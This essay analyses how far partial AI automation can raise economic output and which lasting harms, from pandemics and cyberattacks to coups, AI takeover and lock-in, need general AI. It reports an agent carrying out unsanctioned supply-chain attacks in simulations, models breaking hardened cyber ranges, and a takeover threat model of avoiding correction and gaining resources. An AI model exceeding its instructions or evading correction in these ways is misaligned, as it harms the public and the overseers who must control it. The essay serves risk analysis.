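*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same ceiling and also gets 100 times for 90% automation and σ = 0.5. The ceiling rises with σ because a higher σ means that doing more of the automated tasks can better make up for a shortage of the others. For instance, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis might catch diseases early and need fewer operations.

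Partial automation can therefore raise output only up to a finite limit, which only full automation removes. But that limit can be high enough to allow as much growth as the whole industrial era. The economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. That is about a twentyfold increase. Another twentyfold increase with the same number of people would require AI to take over 95% of tasks at σ = 0, about 88% at σ = 0.3 and about 78% at σ = 0.5. So a change of this size needs nearly full automation only if tasks are very poor substitutes for each other.

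The share of tasks that AI can do is also different from generality. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) classes 62% of American workers as having cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. If AI did all of that work and nothing else, output could rise at most 2.7-fold at σ = 0 and 7-fold at σ = 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI doesn't require physical skills, so an AGI that met it might be unable to raise output twentyfold through automation alone. To do so, it would also have to produce good robots, or inventions that made builders and nurses far more productive, which the simple model leaves out. Conversely, many narrow programs and robots might together do 90% of tasks.

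The figures also assume that people can move freely to the tasks that remain. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate the gain if AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks, which they take to be roughly a third of the economy's work, while the output of every other task stays the same. At σ = 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%, whereas the simple model with free movement would allow a rise of nearly 80%. The gap is wider at 95% automation, where GDP could reach at most 3.6 times its starting level if the output of the other tasks cannot rise, and 72 times if everyone moves to them. Retraining takes time, so the lower figures are a better guide to the first few years and the higher ones to later decades.

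### Speed and physical inputs

The ceiling limits how far output can rise, but not how fast. A hundredfold rise requires growth of 26% a year over 20 years, or less than 5% a year over a century. The faster rise would leave institutions very little time to adapt. The slower one would still exceed the growth of the last 150 years, but governments have some practice in managing that kind of change. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% in a year, a pace at which output would increase a hundredfold in less than 18 years.

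Even if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, output grows faster and faster. Suppose σ = 0.5, the economy is always at its ceiling, and AI takes over another 1% of the original tasks each year. Output then grows by 2% in the first year, by 4% in the year after AI reaches half of the tasks, and by 23% in the year after it reaches 90%. Each task that AI takes over frees people to work on the remaining ones, and the fewer tasks remain, the more labour each one gains. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find that most of the growth comes when AI takes over the last tasks.

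This supports the view that AGI is the deciding question, because the fastest growth comes when AI can do nearly everything. It also means ordinary growth during the early decades would be weak evidence against very fast growth later. However, output in this example has already quadrupled by the time AI does half the tasks. That would be a very large change over ten years, but it is much less remarkable over the fifty years it takes here.

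The model also leaves out the resources that automated tasks require. If no task can substitute for another, a tenfold rise in output requires ten times as much of *every* task, including those that AI does, and that means building more data centres, power stations and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. With so little hardware, even software as capable as a person would have had a limited effect on output.

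Land and energy seem less likely to stop growth early on. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that towns and buildings cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and that the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. On these figures, output could rise more than sixtyfold before land ran out, and much further before energy did, even without any gains in efficiency.

The time it takes to build things could matter sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu's best precedent for rapid expansion is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. They find it plausible that an economy with AI could double that peak. But China was copying technology that already worked elsewhere, while an economy transformed by AI would have to build factories and power systems that nobody had built before.

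### How strong the bottlenecks are

At 90% automation, σ = 0.3 gives 27 times and σ = 0.5 gives 100 times, so the evidence for σ matters a great deal. Most of it comes from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital (machines, buildings and software). Jones and Tonetti cite one review with an average elasticity of 0.3 and individual studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as an upper limit for σ, because firms replace labour with capital partly by automating new tasks, as well as by using more of some tasks and less of others. They choose 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, which makes bottlenecks much weaker.

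The history of computers is further evidence that tasks are complements. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as a chip from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would have risen as it got cheaper, because businesses would have bought so much more of it.

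If σ were 1, there would be no ceiling at all. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, discuss an early model of this kind by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which automation permanently raises the growth rate:

long-run growth of output per person = g ÷ (1 − α)

Here g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of income that goes to capital, which rises with automation. If g is 1%, raising α from a third to two thirds doubles economic growth from 1.5% to 3%. But *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that the model implies growth and the capital share should have risen as machines spread, whereas both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the 20th century.

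So σ is probably below 1, and there is probably a limit to how much partial automation can raise output. But all of this evidence comes from machines that could do a limited range of tasks, so it may be a poor guide to an economy in which one system can switch between thousands of them.

### What growth models assume

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. The amount of automation they assume, which ranges from about 5% of tasks to all of them, is at least as important.

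The lowest well-known estimate is from Acemoglu (2025). *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the rise in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, at no more than 0.66% over ten years. It uses Hulten's theorem, which says that the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Acemoglu starts from estimates that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those, which leaves just under 5% of all tasks. A 0.66% gain therefore implies an average saving of about 14% per task. GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, partly because firms would also invest more.

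Acemoglu's forecast is about AI that does very little of the economy's work. Even if AI did those 5% of tasks for free, the gain would be at most 5% at σ = 0 and about 10% at σ = 0.5. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he leaves out AI's most important potential effects on the economy, yet presents his result as a conclusion about AI as a whole. The objection is fair if someone uses his estimate to dismiss transformative AI. He may well be right about what today's tools will do by the early 2030s, but his result shows very little about AI that could do half of all work.

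Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, consider larger shares in three scenarios for 2030. They describe the scenarios as illustrations and give them no probabilities.

- **Modest:** AI does or helps with 4% of the work that people did in 2024, and GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI.
- **Substantial:** the share is 12% and GDP is 8.3% higher.
- **Extreme:** the share is 30%, which is almost half of all cognitive work, and GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year.

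They call the effects of the extreme scenario "transformative". A 32% rise in GDP is far smaller than what Karnofsky meant by the word, though growth of 15% a year would meet his standard if it lasted two decades.

At σ = 0.5, the value used in the scenarios, the simple model would allow output to double if AI did 30% of tasks. In the scenarios, output rises by only a third because AI cuts the cost of a task by about 55% instead of to zero, capital takes time to build, and many office workers cannot quickly find other jobs, which leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. The scenarios also leave out advances in robotics and some ways faster research could speed up automation, so growth could be higher than projected.

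Partial automation looks more powerful in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment in AI leads to more automation, which raises output and pays for more investment. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. They also ran the model with cautious investors, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation, but became explosive only around full automation.

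These figures seem to show that transformation is possible long before AGI, but the rapid growth might be brief. With the model's default σ of about 0.6, the simple ceiling on output at 30% automation is about 2.5 times its starting level. Growth of 20% a year would reach that ceiling in five years if automation went no further and the economy did not accumulate more capital.

The fast growth in *GATE* also depends on the expectation of full automation. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest for the good of everyone, and in the standard version the planner foresees that AI will eventually do every task. Epoch AI reports that the planner therefore puts a fifth of world output into AI immediately, and calls this unrealistic. Investors who expected AI to stop at 30% of tasks would have much less reason to spend so much. The results are therefore better evidence about an economy on its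 way to full automation than about one that stays partly automated.

In the model, AI also replaces physical workers without robots, but the model leaves out non-AI technological progress, which would speed up growth. Potlogea and Ho think its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI does not treat the model's outputs as its own forecasts.

Jones and Tonetti find much lower growth with much more automation. They estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in American business in 2023, up from 33% in 1950. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT to research the history of individual tasks, a measurement they call heroic. They calculate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if no new tasks had been automated after that year. On their account, most modern growth has come from partial automation, which is one reason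 to take its potential seriously.

Jones and Tonetti's percentages are not comparable with those of Korinek and colleagues, who count only tasks that people did in 2024. To get from 81% to 90% on Jones and Tonetti's scale, AI would have to take over almost half of the work that people still do.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two rates of future progress. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 if AI can eventually do every task. Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out physical limits, not a forecast. If people must always do the last 3% of tasks, growth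 eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

At the slower rate of progress, it makes no visible difference for the next 75 years whether AI can eventually do all tasks or only 97% of them. What matters in that period is how quickly AI takes over tasks. Although the last 3% would eventually stop rapid growth, under the simple formula output could rise about 14-fold as the share of tasks that people do falls from 19% to 3%. That would count as a transformation if it happened within a few decades.

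Models of complete automation are at the far end of the range. Aghion and colleagues showed that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research. If automation were only nearly complete, they wrote, growth might still be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving activities to take up a growing share of the economy. For example, farming became so productive that it is now a small part of GDP, so further progress in farming adds little to growth.

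Erdil and Besiroglu explain that full automation is different because a company can buy more AI workers, while nobody can manufacture more human ones. Once AI can do all the work, an economy can use its output to expand every important input, and the larger research effort also produces new ideas. They calculate that growth then accelerates if doubling the number of machines and AI workers raises output by about 60% or more, even though ideas get harder to find. They also find that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new ideas if an AI worker cost about $15,000 in hardware and electricity and people invested a fifth of output. This second result does not hold at 2023 prices if the estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain is ten times higher.

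Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They concede that explosive growth might not happen if people still did a quarter of tasks and σ was about a third. The simple ceiling on output would then be 8 times its starting level, which output growing by 30% a year would reach within eight years.

Other economists think rapid automation might overcome the bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That is more likely if AI also automates AI research.

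Together, the models suggest that explosive growth that continues indefinitely requires AI that can do practically everything, including physical work, while a rise in output per person as large as that of the last 150 years requires AI to do only most tasks. Such a rise would be a transformation in Karnofsky's sense only if it took decades or less, and the models disagree most about how long it would take. AI could also be transformative without making anyone richer, for example if surveillance or autonomous weapons changed who has power. Jones adds that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward, because damage to a single essential link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it.

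### Evidence from AI already in use

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has become very good at writing code, which is only one part of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. We would expect this gap if people still had to test the code, review it and decide what to build.

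The simple model gives a rough idea of how large those other steps might be. Suppose that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, nothing else changes, and no step can replace another. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the total effort. Even if coding took no effort, releases could rise by at most 56% until AI took over some of the other steps.

The calculation is only an illustration, because more coding activity might also mean longer programs or more abandoned experiments. The study is good evidence that a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in the finished product, but it can't show how long this will last. Testing and review are also done on a computer, and a later system might do them as well as it writes code, though deciding what customers want could be harder to automate.

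Estimates of how much AI helps with a single task also depend on what they include. Korinek and colleagues assume gains of 35 to 57% in output per worker on tasks where people use AI in 2026, based on field trials and studies of leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude implies a gain of almost five times, but Korinek and colleagues use the lower figures because these cover the whole process. In their extreme scenario the gain grows to about 2.2 times by 2030, which is still well below the estimate from the Claude conversations.

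Firms also have to adopt AI before it can affect output. According to the US Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025. But a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for a single task. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 the tasks AI affected made up 14% of all work, and that people used AI 10% of the time on those tasks, which comes to 1.4% of all work. That share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years to reach the 30% in their extreme scenario by the start of 2030.

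The Census figures show that AI had not yet spread far enough to test most of these growth models. They cover tools that usually need a person to check the work, and they do not measure what AI could do if firms used it fully. A system that could do a whole job might spread faster, because firms would not have to redesign the job around it, or more slowly, because of laws and distrust. Korinek and colleagues note that the small effects on employment so far are consistent both with modest change in the future and with the first stage of extreme change. It would be more informative if the rise in finished products caught up with the rise in coding, because that would mean AI had begun to remove the bottlenecks.

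## Which lasting harms need general AI

The bottlenecks that limit growth may not limit AI's dangers, since someone who wants to cause damage may need help with only one or two tasks. Whether AI that still lacks many human abilities could do *permanent* damage depends heavily on the danger, and so does the importance of AGI.

Every harm requires a series of steps, and AI matters most for the steps that people could not or would not do. Some harms require only an AI that excels in one domain, such as finding flaws in software. Others require an agent that can pursue a goal across many domains without supervision, or a workforce of AI systems that leaves almost nothing for people to do.

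The size of a harm is also different from how long it lasts. Suppose one disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, while another has a 0.5% chance and would kill everyone. Each kills 40 million people on average, so a donor who counts only people alive today might rank them equally. A longtermist would consider extinction far worse, because the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild.

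An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Extinction is one example, and a tyranny that never ended would be another. Unlike extinction, a tyranny lasts only while somebody defends it against rebels, rivals and its own decay, and people have never managed to do that indefinitely.

### Engineered pandemics

Someone who wants to cause a pandemic has to obtain or design a dangerous pathogen, produce it and release it. The disease then has to spread faster than people can contain it. An AI that was good at only one science might help with the design or guide an amateur through the laboratory work. People could do the rest, so this harm does not require AGI.

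It is uncertain how much such guidance helps, because laboratory work takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Neither group received instructions for the experiments.

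Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So LLMs did not turn novices into capable virologists. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

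Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no effect. Participants with LLMs also tended to get further before they failed. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants with and without LLMs named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

LLMs make a much larger difference to work that people do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Novices did about equally well with and without LLMs on only one test, which asked for long answers about virology. Together, the two studies suggest that a high score on a written test overstates how much a model helps in the lab. But neither study shows what later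 models can do, or how much they would help a biologist who already has the practical skills.

Killing everyone would be far harder than starting a pandemic. If a disease killed 99% of people, about 80 million would survive, roughly as many as lived on Earth three thousand years ago. A pathogen could cause extinction only if it reached almost every isolated community, or if the survivors could not feed themselves after farming and industry collapsed. A hostile AI that could act in the world might keep attacking the survivors, which makes extinction more likely if AGI exists. Donors who stop expecting AGI should therefore still worry about very large pandemics, but the longtermists among them should think it less likely that one would be existential.

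### Cyberattacks

A cyberattacker has to find a way into a network, move between machines and take control before anyone intervenes. These steps all belong to one domain, but an AI that does them alone also has to plan and adapt for many hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10, and AISI found that it also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

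Both networks were small and undefended. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. At that price, an attacker with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 runs.

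The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and an error in AISI's setup let the models reach protected machines more directly than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. However, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

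The models that broke Zero Energy are general-purpose models, even though hacking is a single domain. Companies trying to build AGI may therefore produce models capable of dangerous hacking even if they never reach AGI. A donor who thinks AGI is decades off can't conclude that serious cyberattacks by AI are too.

A cyberattack could kill many people if it shut down hospitals or power grids, but engineers can usually restore the damaged systems. To cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to set off something else, such as a nuclear war after a false warning. It could also help people or AI seize power. For a longtermist, AI's skill at cyberattacks matters mostly because it could lead to those other harms.

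### Surveillance and lasting authoritarian rule

An authoritarian government that wants to stay in power has to find its opponents, stop them from organising, and keep its police and soldiers loyal. AI that could only interpret messages, faces and movements would make it much cheaper to find opponents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, and software could now do much of their reading and listening.

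But the Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters of 1989, and the East German government still fell, partly because security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowds and the Soviet Union did not send troops. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. AI would remove this check only if it replaced the soldiers as well as the spies. That would take capable autonomous weapons and AI to direct them, which is far more than surveillance requires but could still fall short of AGI.

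A durable regime can still be far from permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, and better surveillance cuts this to 1%. Its chance of surviving for 20 years rises from 67% to 82%, but its chance of surviving for a thousand years rises only to about 1 in 23,000. Halving the annual chance of collapse therefore matters a great deal to people who live under the regime but has very little effect on the distant future.

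The 20-year figure can still matter to a longtermist. If AGI arrives during those 20 years, a dictatorship that has survived until then might use it to make itself permanent. In that case, surveillance by less general AI contributes to an existential risk, but the risk still depends on AGI.

Evidence about how AI affects the survival of regimes is thin. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists surveillance among the ways AI could lead to totalitarian rule, and says that this threat has received little empirical study. Much of the argument depends on the history of regimes that had no AI to replace their soldiers.

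### Seizure of power by a small group

Seizing power has always required many people to help, or at least obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this requirement in three ways. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI that governments and armies later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

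How capable the AI has to be therefore depends on how many people the plotters still need. Suppose each of these people has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing the plot, they decide independently, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the plot needs n people, its chance of success is:

chance that nobody refuses = 0.95^n

A plot that needs 1,000 people has almost no chance of succeeding. Replacing 90% of them with AI leaves 100 people and raises the chance to only 0.6%, while replacing 99% leaves 10 and raises it to 60%. As in the growth models, most of the change comes when AI takes over the last few roles.

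In practice, one refusal seldom stops a coup, and people often obey because they expect everyone else to. What the plotters need from AI also depends on who they are, so the same AI could be enough for a coup in one country and useless for one in another. A president who already commands a loyal army may need AI only to replace a few reluctant officials, while the head of an AI company would need it to replace or defeat an army.

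Plotters could also use AI to persuade people instead of replacing them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. This is good evidence that AI has become very persuasive, and because persuasion is a single domain, it may not require general AI. But giving money to a charity is a small and respectable act, while an officer asked to fire on a crowd risks prison and can talk to colleagues who object.

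A coup could cause terrible harm without producing a lasting regime. Others may overthrow the new rulers, who will eventually die in any case. To make their rule permanent, the rulers would need AI that could police their own supporters and carry on their policies after they die. Such AI would be much closer to AGI than the AI that helped them take power.

The plotters might also lose control of their coup to misaligned AI. According to one reply in the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, they would make it very easy for such an AI to seize power, because they would have to trust it with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it.

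### Takeover by misaligned AI

To take over, a misaligned AI would have to pursue goals its developers did not intend, avoid correction, gain money and computing power, and overcome any human resistance. It would then need electricity, repairs and new chips to keep its data centres running, so it would have to keep people working for it or control robots that could do the same work.

Human extinction would be harder for an AI to cause than a takeover, at least if the AI planned to survive. An AI that had seized power but still depended on human engineers would have a reason to keep them alive. To do without people, it would need nearly full automation of the physical economy, which is more than many definitions of AGI require. However, an AI that planned badly might kill everyone and then stop working. A takeover could also be permanent even if people survived, because the AI could go on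 defending its position.

Whether the AI has to be an AGI depends partly on what the term means. In a comment on Zvi's LessWrong post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argued that a system could wipe out humanity and "still not be an AGI". He imagined LLMs that become good enough at long tasks to automate AI research and produce a lethal successor. In his view, the successor would only imitate a general intelligence, like an immense flowchart that lists a suitable action for every situation. He thought this scenario unlikely because he expected developers to run out of computing power first. He agreed that policy should be largely the same whether or not such a system counts as an AGI.

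Ruthenis defines AGI by how a system works inside, whereas Morris and colleagues define it by what the system can do. An AI that imitated a general intelligence well enough to defeat humanity might well be an AGI by Morris and colleagues' definition. Ruthenis's argument is therefore a good reason not to relax merely because LLMs don't think as people do, but a much weaker reason to expect a takeover by AI with only a few skills.

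An AI might be excellent at hacking, deception, strategy and running factories even if it couldn't raise a child or judge a painting. It would have most of the abilities that matter in a struggle for power, though it would fall short of some definitions of AGI. A takeover seems to require this broad set of abilities and the autonomy to use them for months, but not every human ability.

Current agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach victims through software they rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber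 activity were off in these tests.

This is evidence that capable agents may exceed their instructions, and Zero Energy is evidence that they can break into networks. Neither result comes close to showing that AI would attempt a takeover or succeed at one. An agent that exceeds its instructions to finish a task may have no goal beyond that task, and nobody has tested whether AI could defeat a government that was trying to stop it.

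### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems also cannot function without human work. The loss of control might then go as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another, and firms and states that refuse to use it fall behind.
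2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so people have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens. Some states that live on oil revenue already have this problem.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist.
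5. Eventually people can no longer command enough resources to influence what happens, or perhaps even to feed themselves.

Specialised systems could together bring this about, just as a single AGI could, but only if they replaced people almost completely. In the simple growth model from the previous section, if AI does 90% of tasks for free, all income goes to the people who do the remaining 10%, because only their labour is still scarce. In reality the owners of AI would charge for it, but irreplaceable workers could still demand high wages and go on strike.

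So the bottlenecks that hold back growth would also protect people's influence. But the remaining tasks might need so few people that everyone else would have no bargaining power, and a government might stop needing its citizens as soldiers or taxpayers long before AI could do every job. Even so, gradual disempowerment seems to require more automation than a twentyfold rise in output does.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, since the usual ways of forcing change, such as strikes and revolts, would no longer work. In the milder outcomes they describe, people remain rich but have little influence. In the more severe ones, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a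 similar path from the loss of jobs to the loss of basic necessities. It suggests that much of the work to reduce the risk would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People are likely to notice the process, interpret it in different ways and organise against it, and their resistance could slow it, reverse it or turn it into open conflict. He adds that the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause upheaval before such AI exists.

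This is a serious gap, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that competition would punish whoever held back, and that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken opposition. This argument is strongest after AI has replaced most workers, when people have little left to bargain with. It is much weaker for the decades before that, when voters who feared for their jobs could still withhold their votes and essential work. AI that stayed well short of full automation might therefore cause long political struggles and great inequality without permanently disempowering anyone.

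The evidence for gradual disempowerment is almost entirely theory and historical comparison. Labour's share of income in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A lasting fall in that share would be an early sign that their account was right, but it could also have other causes.

### Lock-in of values and institutions

Lock-in depends on AGI more than the other harms do, because it requires somebody to keep a society in the same form indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make this technically feasible, because an institution run by AGI could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

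The argument has three parts. First, a written constitution cannot anticipate every situation, so later generations reinterpret it. A digital mind that held the founders' values could answer new questions as they would have wanted, and exact copies in many places would protect it from damage. Second, AGI systems could carry out those values by doing all of the institution's work, and they could check one another against the stored originals and replace any whose values had drifted. Third, an institution powerful enough to dominate its rivals could protect itself from rebellion, invasion and most natural disasters.

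Human institutions fail at every one of these. People die, and their successors have different experiences and ambitions. A dictator can write down his wishes but cannot make the generals who serve his grandchildren care about them. For an institution to have at least an even chance of surviving a million years, its risk of collapse has to be below about 1 in 1.4 million a year, which is more than 14,000 times lower than the 1% in the earlier example.

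AI that isn't general could help a regime last longer, but it could hardly achieve a reduction of that size. People would still have to interpret the rules in new situations, repair the machines, choose new leaders and respond to unfamiliar threats, and each time they could change the institution or make a fatal mistake. The institution can stop depending on people only once AI has taken over all of these roles, so lock-in needs AI that is general in a strong sense. A collection of specialised systems would be enough only if it could also handle unforeseen problems.

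*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible, which is a much weaker standard than what is likely. Anyone who wanted to lock in their values would first have to solve alignment, so that their AI reliably pursued those values. If they failed, the AI might lock in goals of its own. They would also need to defeat or reach agreement with every serious rival. Karnofsky, who thinks lock-in could make this century unusually important, chose it as one of the weakest points of his argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

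Lock-in can also be good. A society might permanently prevent genocide or protect some basic freedoms, and most people would welcome that. The danger is that a few people, or an AI, would choose for everyone who lives afterward, and nobody could correct the choice if it were wrong. For longtermists, this possibility accounts for much of the difference between AGI and lesser AI. Extinction is the main permanent harm that might happen without AGI.

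### The harms compared

The table gives the least general AI that could plausibly cause each harm. It judges evidence by whether anyone has measured the important steps.

| Harm | Generality needed | Could it be permanent? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | One domain, with people doing the physical work | Only if it led to extinction, which is much less likely than a very large death toll | Mixed: large gains on computer tests, no clear gain in a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models |
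| Cyberattack | One domain, plus autonomy if no person directs it | Unlikely, unless it led to a nuclear war or a seizure of power | Strong for simulated networks, weak for catastrophic damage |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | One domain for surveillance, several to replace soldiers and police | Probably not without AGI, though a regime might survive until AGI arrived | Weak: mostly historical comparison |
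| Seizure of power by a small group | Several domains, and more if the plotters start with few supporters | Probably only if AGI then kept the group in power | Good for persuasion, weak for coups |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Autonomy across many domains, and nearly full automation if the AI is to survive without people | Yes | Some for unsanctioned actions and hacking, none for a takeover itself |
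| Gradual disempowerment | Near-complete replacement of people, by one system or many | Possibly, if people lost every means of resisting | Weak: mostly theoretical |
| Lock-in of values or institutions | AGI, or a collection of systems that can do everything AGI can | Yes, or at least for millions of years | Weak: an argument that it is feasible, with no direct test |

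## Which comes first, and how long the gap lasts

AI could begin to transform society, in Karnofsky's sense, while it still lacks many human abilities, and AGI could follow months or decades later. Most potentially permanent harms would become possible only towards the end of that gap. The length of the gap therefore affects whether anyone should prepare for it separately.

A law on autonomous weapons that took three years to pass would come too late for a two-year gap between transformative AI and AGI, but could be useful for seventeen years of a twenty-year gap. A donor who expects the gap to last a few months should judge nearly all AI work by how it would affect the arrival of AGI, while one who expects it to last decades can also fund work solely for its benefits during the gap.

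There might also be no gap, because a company could build AGI while factories, hospitals and ministries still work much as they do today.

### Reasons to expect a long gap

AI has mostly improved in small steps, so it will probably become useful for many important tasks before it can do nearly all of them. But small steps can follow each other quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates by AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings, which would take almost five years at the slower rate and less than three at the faster one. Gradual progress makes a gap of a few weeks unlikely, but the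 gap could still be two or three years.

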